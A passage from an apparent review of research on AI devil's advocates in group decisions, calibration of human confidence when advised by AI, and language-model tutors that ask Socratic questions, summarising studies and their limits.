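Córdova and colleagues tested summaries, devil's advocate messages and nudges only as a bundle, so their results can't show how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy. Almost everyone saw a summary, but only 56% of people with the private AI and 76% of those with the shared one saw a devil's advocate message. For nudges, the figures were 22% and 59%. The summaries could explain much of the improvement, because they counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which is what the group had to do to find the answer. Separating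 the effects would require groups that each got only one kind of message.

The AI's instructions for the shared version also listed which criteria each person had private information about, though not the ratings themselves, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. It would not have this information in most meetings.

Some of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement, since a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In 11 of them, no member had information that favoured A by the end of the discussion, yet six of these groups chose A unanimously, compared with one of the eight similar groups without AI. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI helped some groups to settle on A without having the facts to justify it. Reporting how many individuals voted for A would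 help to separate better judgement from greater agreement.

The AI did not measurably increase people's workload. People preferred the shared version on seven of eight usability questions. On the eighth, whether the AI had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments, the two versions did not differ significantly. Some people disliked the idea that teammates were getting different private messages.

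### Objecting to the group or to its AI adviser

An AI devil's advocate can also argue against another AI. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had 120 groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction and saw one from an AI adviser, and the group then discussed the case. In most groups, a second AI, based on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, argued against either the group's initial majority view or the adviser. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone defended the view it opposed.

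Of the four versions, only the devil's advocate that argued against the adviser throughout significantly improved accuracy over having no devil's advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points. The evidence for it is weak, since the p-value of 0.047 would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Objecting to the majority had no reliable effect. None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the adviser when it was wrong.

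A devil's advocate that opposes the majority and one that opposes the adviser argue for the same answer when the majority agrees with the adviser. They differ only when the majority disagrees with the adviser, because objecting to the majority then means supporting the adviser. The result therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. Chiang and colleagues chose cases that their adviser got right only about 56% of the time, so an AI that always opposed it argued for the right answer in about 44% of cases. If the adviser had been right 95% of the time, the same devil's advocate would nearly always have argued for the wrong answer.

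The successful version also left people less satisfied. Groups that had it were the most accurate, but their members gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a devil's advocate did (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5). Other measures of workload did not differ. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort.

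### Minority views and unequal power

Some groups contain a real dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether an AI could make it easier for such people to speak up. They put 48 Koreans into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the researchers gave the two roles different goals so that they would disagree. Each group made one decision in an ordinary chat and another with an AI that posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

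With the AI, people's satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the decision. Neither workload nor psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, changed significantly. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether people judged better with the AI.

The same team also designed a system that relays the junior's own objections (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Amplifying Minority Voices*). The junior messages the AI privately, and the AI rewrites the message and posts it as its own view. The team warns that amplifying minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases.

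The relay did badly in a later experiment. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave half of 24 groups ordinary AI counterarguments and the other half the relay as well. Juniors rated their overall experience at 3.8 out of 7 without AI, 4.9 with counterarguments and 2.9 with the relay. The relay also lowered their psychological safety by an estimated 1.4 points and put them under more time pressure, because they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its turn. They typed somewhat more with the relay, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Group decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

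The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior felt intimidated when the AI posted their opinion and it made no difference. The relayed messages could contain sincere dissent, but the seniors couldn't know that a person believed them. The junior avoided the risk of speaking openly but also lost any influence that doing so might have brought. Lee and colleagues suggest testing whether people respond differently to the same message if they think it comes from a human.

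Only 12 juniors worked with each version of the AI. The average and spread of the juniors' answers on psychological safety with counterarguments are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the later paper appears to include the earlier groups, and its favourable result for counterarguments is not an independent replication.

### Supplied objections compared with written prompts

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) comes close to comparing the two ways of producing an opposing case. In the study, 45 design students planned improvements to a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students simply reflected on their work. Another third read prompts that led them through possible conflicts between the people affected. The rest got eight objections from a deliberately combative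 AI, each from the point of view of someone the design would affect. All the students then revised their plans.

| | Reflection alone | Written prompts | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| How far they reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Both methods led to more editing and reconsideration than reflection alone, and neither was significantly better on these measures. The AI had the advantage of raising specific objections. For example, it pointed out that some older people don't use smartphones or computers, and one student changed a chatbot to pass people on to a call centre. Three of the 15 students with written prompts added and revised nothing, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. An AI that supplies objections may therefore be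 most useful to people who know too little to produce their own.

Students rated their enjoyment of the AI at 5.1 out of 7, although one felt it had criticised every aspect of the design. Nobody assessed whether the revised designs were better. Han and Martelaro warn that users may treat each objection as an item to tick off, or assume that an idea has passed a real test because it survived the AI's criticism. The AI invented these objections and could not show how many residents shared them.

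### Ritual objections

People stop listening when objections become routine. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the AI sometimes repeated itself or asked for information that nobody had, and participants ignored it or made fun of it. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Lee and colleagues used software to block repeated messages, but seniors still ignored the AI. Some noticed that its position changed when the group's did, which made it seem to be disagreeing for the sake of it rather than out of conviction.

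One remedy is a trigger rule like the one in the hiring experiment, which times objections by when they are judged likely to help instead of by a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues also propose making the group respond, for example by having each member write a short reply or update a rating before the vote. Neither study compared its design with a version that lacked the remedy. Compulsory replies could easily become another ritual, as some of the reflection prompts did.

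### False balance

An AI told to argue the other side will do so even when there is no good case for it. If asked to oppose the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, it could describe heavy smokers who lived to 95. In a 2016 experiment, Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of various economic questions. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling which questions the experts largely agreed on, even though they had seen these numbers.

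Objecting to people's answers does more harm the more often they are right to begin with. Suppose someone is right about 80 of 100 true-or-false claims, and an AI objects to every answer. If its objections change 10% of the right ones, the person loses eight right answers. To make up for that, the objections must change eight of the 20 wrong answers, or 40%, so they have to be four times as persuasive when the person is wrong as when the person is right. For someone who is right 95% of the time, they have to be 19 times as persuasive.

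The trigger rule doesn't solve this problem. It makes an objection more likely when people agree quickly and nobody disagrees, but that also happens when the answer is obvious. A better rule would also depend on how strong the objection is, and would let the AI say that it has found no good one. The AI could also say how much evidence supports each side, though this would bring it closer to giving a verdict. A later section covers systems that show people AI arguments for both answers, which have the same problem.

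### Digging in

Objections can also make people defend their views. The clearest evidence is Nemeth's compensation experiment, where people who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their own position. But she counted thoughts, and a person can list more reasons for a view without becoming surer of it. The design students could tell the AI to stop challenging particular ideas, and 11 of the 15 did. Some of them did this for their plans to use AI.

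Lee and colleagues tried to avoid making people defensive by having their AI acknowledge the group's view before gently questioning it. Han and Martelaro deliberately gave theirs a combative tone, and most students still found it useful. Neither team compared tones, so designers have little evidence for choosing one.

Asking people to produce the objection themselves has better support, because the method that Lord and his colleagues tested reduced the bias that had made people more extreme after reading both sides. An AI could first ask for the best reason against a person's view, and supply one only if the person is stuck or has missed something important. With the smoking claim, someone who can think only of a relative who smoked and lived a long time has learned how weak the opposing case is, and the AI doesn't need to strengthen it.

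## Asking people how sure they are

Someone who hears a good objection may keep the same view but hold it less firmly. An AI can record this change if it asks how likely the person thinks the claim is to be true, rather than only whether it is true. Researchers can later compare people's probabilities with the facts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between people's confidence and how often they are right. The usual score for stated probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not:

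Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose someone judges ten claims, says "90% sure" each time, and gets seven right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Saying 70% each time would have scored 0.21. Saying 50% each time would also have scored 0.25, so overconfidence cancelled out the advantage this person had from judging better than chance.

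Under this rule, people do best by honestly stating how sure they are. If they believe they have a probability p of being right but state q, they can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) calls such a rule "strictly proper".

The improvement from 0.25 to 0.21 comes entirely from calibration. The person still gets the same seven claims right and has no idea which three are wrong. To separate these two abilities, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, split the score into three parts:

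Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the squared gap between each stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that were right. Resolution measures how much that share differs between the answers people were sure of and the ones they doubted. Variability depends only on the overall share of right answers, which is 0.7 for everyone in this table.

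| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 7 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% on four, 50% on six | 4 and 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The person in the bottom row is no better at judging the claims, but knows which six to check, which they could not have learned from better calibration alone.

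### Why confidence matters when an AI advises

When a person and an AI disagree about whether a claim is true, the person should switch to the AI's answer if the AI is more likely to be right. Suppose a reader is right about 60% of claims of some kind and the AI about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the reader is right 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2), and only the AI is right 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8). The reader is therefore right in only about 27% of their disagreements and should usually switch, but a reader who wrongly feels 95% sure will refuse to.

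Too little confidence causes the opposite mistake. A reader who is right 90% of the time would be right in about 69% of disagreements with the same AI, but if they feel only 60% sure, they may accept its wrong answers. Readers who misjudge their own accuracy can therefore rely on the AI too little or too much, even if it reports its confidence honestly.

### Three studies of calibrating people

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, built a framework that sorts each answer by whether the person's confidence was high or low and whether the answer was right. People who are sure but wrong are overconfident, and people who are unsure but right are underconfident. In the other two cases, confidence matches correctness. They sort the AI's answers in the same way. The hardest cases are those where confidence and correctness are mismatched for both the person and the AI, such as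 when the person is right but unsure and the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

This standard is stricter than calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who says they are 80% sure is still wrong one time in five, and each of those errors counts as a mismatch, so no training could remove every mismatch.

In the first study, 94 people guessed whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on profiles listing eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. For each profile, they gave an answer, rated their confidence, saw a statistical model's answer, and then gave a final answer. The model was right on 15 of the 20 profiles. Just over half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated.

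When people disagreed with the model, they made more errors if their confidence didn't match their correctness. This would happen in any group that acts on its confidence, because people keep wrong answers they are sure of and give up right answers they doubt. Participants with worse calibration also ended up with more wrong answers, both when the model was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). But these figures include cases where the person and the model made the same mistake from the start, so they partly reflect how good people were at the task. Showing people the model's confidence didn't improve accuracy or calibration, and they relied on the model less whether it was right or wrong.

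The second study tested three ways to calibrate people's confidence, without the AI, on 241 new participants. It measured expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. The person who said 90% and got seven out of ten right would have an error of 0.2.

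| Method | What people did | Calibration compared with no method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named features that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they were wrong, before rating their confidence | Better | More complex and mentally demanding |
| Betting | Staked up to ten coins on each answer | No significant difference | Needs something to bet with |
| Feedback | Made 20 practice predictions and learned after each whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident, then saw a chart of their results | Better | An extra session, and cases with known answers |

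"Think the opposite" is a version of considering the opposite, which the previous section describes. People who used it also tended to like the process less. Betting and feedback did not make the experience worse than using no method.

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because the coins were worth too little, at half a cent each. The payout rule was also a problem. People won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, so anyone who thought their answer more likely right than wrong did best by betting all ten coins. This was true whether they were 55% or 95% sure, so they had no reason to work out which.

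All three groups got more answers right than people with no method. Ma and colleagues attribute this to more careful thinking, but the feedback group had also seen the right answers to 20 extra profiles and could have learned from them how income relates to jobs and education. People with no method had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the think-the-opposite and feedback groups rated theirs, so users' own ratings are a poor measure of their calibration.

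The third study reintroduced the model and showed its confidence to all 117 participants, 57 of whom did the feedback session first. The trained group was better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the model, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence. They made fewer errors than the untrained group when the model was right, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was higher than the untrained group's and higher than the model's 75%, which is what they would have scored by always following the model.

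The trained group had mostly achieved this before seeing any advice. They were right 78% of the time unaided, and the model's answers did not significantly improve on that. Training also did not significantly change accuracy in cases where person and model first disagreed, which are the best test of whether people know when to switch. The untrained group saw only a few demonstration profiles, so the trained group's advantage may come from extra practice. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same practice and the right answers, but only one group feedback on confidence.

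Siding with the more confident party also led to errors. When the model was sure and wrong, or unsure and right, trained people made more errors than untrained people. Such cases are common even with a calibrated model. In the first study's 20 profiles, the model was sure and wrong once, and unsure and right six times. Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before they train people to act on confidence.

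### Training and feedback in forecasting

People can easily practice on questions about incomes and get the answers instantly, but many real claims take months to settle. Mellers and colleagues studied such claims in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2013, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of 199 geopolitical outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until each question closed.

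The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of probability training. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. In the first year, people who worked alone scored 0.36 with the training and 0.40 without it in the middle weeks of a question. These scores count both possible outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2. Always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

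The gain on any one forecast was modest, but it lasted through tournament seasons of eight to ten months. Training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the statistical evidence was stronger for resolution. The trained forecasters had therefore done more than lower their probability estimates, perhaps because the training taught them how to find evidence as well as how to express doubt. These volunteers all had degrees and had signed up to make forecasts, so someone who casually reads the news might gain less.

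Forecasters remained somewhat overconfident, especially when they said 100%. Such forecasts were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to a failure to update forecasts. An AI that has recorded someone's confidence rating could ask for a new one when relevant evidence appears.

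Forecasters could also see their Brier scores, which Mellers and colleagues think helped them stay calibrated. But this feedback wasn't limited to one randomly chosen group, so the tournament can't show how much difference it made.

A single score can also mislead. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with past events, and went lower as the deadline approached. With under three weeks left, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. An AI that treated this outcome as proof of bad reasoning would mislead people.

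### Whether asking changes the judgement

People may think differently when they rate their confidence, an effect psychologists call reactivity. In some experiments, people who rated their confidence took longer over their answers and got more of them right, possibly because the question made them less certain and so more careful. In others, the ratings slowed people down without making them significantly more accurate. The effect may depend on how much people trusted their own reasoning beforehand.

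There is more evidence about a related rating, in which people predict whether they will remember something they have just studied. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* pooled 175 experiments with 15,079 adults and found that making these predictions improved memory by 0.22 standard deviations. This would put the average person who made predictions ahead of about 59% of those who didn't. Remembering a word is very different from judging a news story, so this is only weak evidence that rating confidence would help people judge news. Everyone in the studies by Ma and colleagues rated their confidence, so those studies can't show whether doing so helped.

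### How using AI changes people's view of their own performance

When people work with an AI, they have to judge a result that they and the AI produced together, which makes it harder to know how much they understand on their own. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that the quality of people's work used to be a fair guide to their competence, but a novice with AI can now produce work that looks like an expert's.

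The best-known experiments on this question are weaker evidence than their paper's title suggests. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to help them solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. On average, they solved 13.0 correctly but thought they had solved 16.5. A second study with 452 people added a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

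| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| People's estimate of their score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and left their overestimates almost unchanged. People were bad at judging their performance with or without it.

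The causes may still differ. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. On average, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would get about 18 right, but it got 13.65. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT, which information about its accuracy could correct. A current model would probably solve nearly all these problems, and someone who copied its answers and guessed 17 would be underestimating their score. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves slightly more.

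Other studies suggest that the feeling of having learned something from an AI is unreliable. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make people think, one of which gave guided hints. The 85 participants reported high understanding after using the standard chatbot but learned least from it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) similarly found that people who had used AI on simple tasks became worse at judging how much time it saved, and then chose to use it more often. Using a tool does not teach people to judge its effects accurately if they never see a measurement to compare with their impressions.

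This inflated confidence may not carry over to other contexts. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that AI advice made people more confident about the task in front of them, but that elsewhere they seemed to return to their earlier beliefs about their ability. People also gave the AI some of the credit.

### When people copy the AI's confidence

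An AI that states its confidence can influence people's confidence in their own answers, even on later tasks. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people did an income-guessing task in three rounds of 40 profiles. They worked alone in the first and third rounds and with an AI in the second. The AI's average confidence was 80%, which matched its accuracy.

During the second round, people's average confidence moved towards the AI's. In the third round, without the AI, it was still closer to the AI's than it had been in the first. People's accuracy did not change. They were right only about 64% of the time when they answered alone, so a confidence of 80% was appropriate for the AI but too high for them. In the second round, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate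 people were slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation had almost disappeared by the third (0.03).

It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decision itself while people watched. But telling people after each answer whether they were right weakened the effect, and in that group the change from the first round to the third was no longer significant.

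The experiment had no group that worked without an AI and no group with a less confident AI, so practice could explain some of the change. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, while others who began less confident than it became more confident. That fits people copying the AI, but unusually high or low ratings also tend to move towards the average when people are measured again.

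Participants rated their own confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer. Committing to an answer first, as in some of the forcing designs described earlier, therefore doesn't fully protect people, because the confidence they saw the AI express on earlier questions still influences them on the next one.

### What an AI should do with the number

A confidence rating is most useful if the AI compares it with the person's reasons. Suppose a reader sees a headline saying that accidents fell by a third at junctions where a council installed speed cameras, and is 90% sure that the cameras caused the fall. The AI asks why they are so sure, and the reader replies that drivers slow down when they see a camera. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that accidents would have fallen anyway, because councils often install cameras after an unusually bad year, and the following year is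 usually better.

The AI could then ask how the council chose the junctions, and ask for a new rating. A reader who drops to 65% has noticed that their first rating was higher than the evidence supported. A reader who stays at 90% because accidents didn't fall at similar junctions without cameras now has a much better reason for that rating. The AI can ask these questions without knowing whether the cameras worked, but it needs to recognise a weak reason. None of the studies above tested an AI that follows up in this way. The closest is the think-the-opposite method, which used the same questions whatever people answered.

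The AI should sometimes question low ratings as well. If a reader gives the comparison with other junctions but is only 55% sure, the AI could ask what is holding them back. Someone who has good reasons but doesn't trust them may later give way to a confident AI that is wrong. Questioning only high ratings would also teach people to enter 60% to avoid being questioned. The AI doesn't need to question readers who have good reasons for their high confidence, which saves them time.

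An AI could keep a record of people's confidence in many claims and show them how often they were right at each level of confidence. It can only use claims that have since been settled, and it needs a lot of them. Someone who is right 80% of the time will typically get 14 to 18 right out of 20, so 20 claims aren't enough to distinguish that person from someone who is right 70% of the time. Ma and colleagues showed people a chart that divided 20 predictions into five groups, an average of four per group. In a group of four, one answer changes the result by 25 percentage points. With 100 claims at the same level of confidence, the typical error shrinks to about four points.

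Li and colleagues instead suggest pairing overconfident people with AIs that express less confidence. This might work, but an AI that understated its confidence for that purpose would mislead people about how far to trust it. Showing people their own track record next to the AI's would address the same problem without misleading them.

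## How a language model chooses what to ask next

A follow-up question only helps if it fits what the person has just said. On every turn, a tutoring system therefore has to diagnose the person's argument, choose a dialogue move, word it, and check the wording before sending it. A chatbot with a general instruction to "be Socratic" does all of this in one go, so when it asks a bad question, it is hard to see which step went wrong. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models and found that newer systems increasingly separate the choice of move from its wording. These systems always reply, so they don't need a rule like the trigger rule for group discussions, which decided whether an AI should speak.

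### The parts of an argument

To diagnose an argument, a system needs a description of what a complete one contains. In a widely used description by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, the claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, the grounds are the evidence for it, and the warrant is the assumption that makes the evidence support the claim. Suppose someone says that a mayoral candidate is unfit for office because his close friend took bribes. The claim is that the candidate is unfit, and the grounds are the friend's bribes. The unstated warrant is that a friend's dishonesty shows that the candidate is dishonest too.

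Each part of an argument calls for a different question. If the grounds are doubtful, a tutor can ask how the speaker knows about the bribes. Here the facts may be accurate and the warrant is the weak part, so asking about the facts would waste the speaker's time.

### LFTutor's four steps

LFTutor is a system that teaches people to recognise logical fallacies. Minjing Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich describe it in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*. The student reads a passage that contains a fallacy and defends it, and LFTutor argues back. It goes through these steps on every turn:

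1. It compares the student's reply with a "disagreement bank", a list of the points the two have already argued about and the examples and assumptions the student used. If the student makes a new claim, LFTutor adds it to the list. If the student repeats an old claim with an old example or assumption, LFTutor asks for a new one and skips the next two steps.
2. It looks for four features in the reply, listed in the table below. It may find several.
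3. It picks one strategy, taking the highest in the table that applies.
4. It writes a reply using that strategy. A second model checks that the reply follows the strategy and stays on the subject, and LFTutor rewrites it until it passes.

| What LFTutor finds | Part of the argument | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The student asks what is wrong with the passage | Claim | Respond by explaining the flaw |
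| The student gives no evidence | Grounds | Ask for evidence |
| The student gives evidence but doesn't connect it to the claim | Warrant | Challenge the hidden assumption |
| The argument is complete but clearly flawed | All three | Refute it |

Shi and colleagues call these features "intents", although only the first is something the student wants. The evidence and assumption strategies use two of the Socratic question types described earlier. Refutation comes last because the tutor can't fairly attack an argument before the student has finished making it.

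Suppose a student defends the passage about the candidate by writing that he obviously can't be trusted. This claim is new, so LFTutor stores it. The student has given no evidence, so LFTutor asks what the candidate has done to deserve distrust. The student replies that his best friend took bribes. LFTutor has already stored the claim but not this example, so it moves on and asks what a friend's bribes show about the candidate. The student answers that close friends always share the same values. The argument is now complete, and LFTutor refutes it, perhaps by pointing out that many people have no idea what a close friend is doing. If the student then repeats that the friend took bribes, LFTutor finds both the claim and the example in its memory and asks for a new reason.

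None of the four features is a sound argument. If the student had replied that the candidate approved the contracts his friend took bribes for, that would be a good reason to doubt the candidate, but LFTutor has no strategy for agreeing. Shi and colleagues count it as a fault when a tutor comes to agree with the student. This makes sense for their material, passages from American presidential debates that human annotators had labelled as fallacious. But someone checking an ordinary news story may be right, so a tutor for that purpose would need a way to concede.

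### Testing LFTutor

The design responds to faults that Shi and colleagues found in a pilot study. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play both teacher and student in 100 dialogues of ten rounds each, and three people read them. In 90% of the dialogues, the teacher relied on one strategy, telling the student to consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. In 60%, it repeated what the student had said without adding anything, and in 53% it never explicitly challenged the student. In 43%, it used terms such as "ad hominem" without explaining them, and in 35% it wandered off the subject.

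They then compared LFTutor with two simpler tutors that also ran on GPT-4o. Each tutor held 1,000 dialogues with a simulated student, and another language model judged whether each dialogue avoided eight faults. On average, the tutor with basic instructions avoided a given fault in 31% of dialogues. The tutor that was also told which faults to avoid did so in 62%, and LFTutor did so in 85%. The basic tutor held its position in only 9% of dialogues, compared with 88% for LFTutor. LFTutor's extra steps raised the cost of 1,000 dialogues from about $80 to $106.

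Without the checking step, the share of dialogues in which LFTutor asked for evidence fell from 96% to 55%. Letting the tutor use several strategies at once made it much more likely to give in to the student. But when Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the basic tutor already did well, and LFTutor raised the average by only about eight points. Much of LFTutor's advantage therefore came from making up for GPT-4o's weaknesses, and it may be smaller still with current models.

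Shi and colleagues also had 20 people debate with both LFTutor and the basic tutor, for five to ten rounds each, and rate them from 1 to 5. LFTutor got significantly better ratings on eight of nine questions, including helpfulness (4.15 versus 3.35). The researchers did not test whether participants could spot fallacies in new passages afterwards, so the study does not show whether they learned anything. Every passage they discussed was fallacious, so they could also have become more inclined to call any argument a fallacy.

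Checking a question can improve its wording as well as keep it on topic. *Reflecting in the Reflection* (Holub, Ryymin and Alves, 2026) used one model to draft a reflection question for school pupils and another to coach it. The coach could only ask questions, and the exchange ended when it judged the draft good enough. A stronger model judged the results deeper and more relevant than questions written in a single attempt. Stopping then worked better than always doing five or ten rounds, because long exchanges tended to drift or make the question too complicated.

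### Planning a path to a contradiction

One weakness of LFTutor was that it gave the student a clear direction in only 44% of dialogues. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a plan, since LFTutor chooses each move in response to the student's latest reply. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2025), a model plans the whole conversation before it starts.

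Their method helps beginners find mistakes in computer programs. In one example, a student has to write a function that averages two numbers and squares the result. For 1 and 3, the function should return 4, but it returns 6.25. The student wrote the average as x + y / 2, believing that the computer adds before it divides. The computer divides first, so 1 + 3 / 2 comes to 2.5 instead of 2.

The model first writes a chain of deductions that ends by contradicting the student's belief. It then turns each deduction into a question:

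1. What are x and y? The student says 1 and 3.
2. What does 1 + 3 / 2 come to? The student, who thinks addition comes first, says 2.
3. What did the function return? It returned 6.25.
4. What number did the function square to get that? It must have been 2.5.
5. So what did 1 + 3 / 2 come to? It must have been 2.5, which contradicts the student's answer of 2.

No step may rely on knowledge that the student's false belief rules out. If the tutor mentioned in step 2 that division comes first, it would give away the answer.

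The student has to give up the prediction because it contradicts what the program did, whereas Laches could have withdrawn either of his two conflicting statements.

An AI can handle some misleading claims in the same way. Suppose an article says that investors have their money back because a share price fell by 50% and then rose by 50%. The AI can ask what £100 of shares was worth after the fall (£50), how much a rise of 50% adds to that (£25), and what the investor has now (£75). By answering, the reader works out that the article is wrong. For a claim like the one about phone bans, a planned series of questions could only lead the reader to the gap in the evidence.

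Al-Hossami and Bunescu tested six models in 14 configurations on 227 faulty programs. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, produced valid chains of deductions for 91% of the programs, compared with 60% for one configuration of the smaller GPT-5-mini. Turning a chain into questions was easier, and in the best configuration 98.7% of the conversations were valid throughout. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the chains and questions. An expert programmer agreed with its ratings on 77% of 30 sampled chains and 97% of 88 questions. Many of the disagreements about chains concerned technical terms that would not have misled a student.

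The task was also easier than real tutoring. The system received a description of the student's misconception, which a tutor normally has to work out, and wrote the student's replies itself. A real student might get stuck at the fourth question. Al-Hossami and Bunescu leave that problem to future work.

### Training a model to ask instead of answer

LFTutor and the debugging system control a general-purpose model through instructions. Another approach is to train the model to ask questions by default. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Direct Answering*, where they trained a small version of Qwen, a language model from China, to discuss science with children aged 8 to 12.

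They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The examples were 797 tutoring dialogues, about half of which the team rebuilt from children's conversations with a question-answering service. The rest were synthetic. Reinforcement learning followed. For each prompt, the model wrote eight replies, a formula scored them, and training made replies like the better-scoring ones more likely. The formula was:

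Reward = 0.4 × depth + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness

Depth measures whether the reply requires harder thinking than the child's question did. Another model rates both on a six-level scale from remembering to creating, and depth is the difference between the ratings divided by 5. Engagement runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for replies with features such as analogies and open questions. Directness is a penalty for giving away the answer, calculated as the share of the topic's listed keywords, such as "photosynthesis", that the tutor uses before the child, who is supposed to arrive at them.

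Suppose a child asks why plants need sunlight, and the topic has four keywords. The question is at level 2. The tutor's reply is at level 4, has an engagement score of 0.5 and gives away one keyword. The reward is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.31. Avoiding the keyword would add 0.05, but raising the reply by one level would add 0.08. A reply that gives away part of the answer can therefore get a higher reward than one that doesn't, if it is demanding enough.

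The team tested four versions on 30 new questions, with a larger Qwen model playing the child for up to four rounds.

| Version | Child reached the idea and tutor used no keywords | Tutor used a keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30% | 30% |
| After fine-tuning | 50% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning and the full reward | 43% | 23% |
| The same, but without the penalty | 63% | 13% |

Removing the penalty for giving away the answer seems to have made the tutor give it away less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words that would have made useful hints. But the success rates of 43% and 63% are only 13 and 19 questions out of 30, so the difference could easily be chance.

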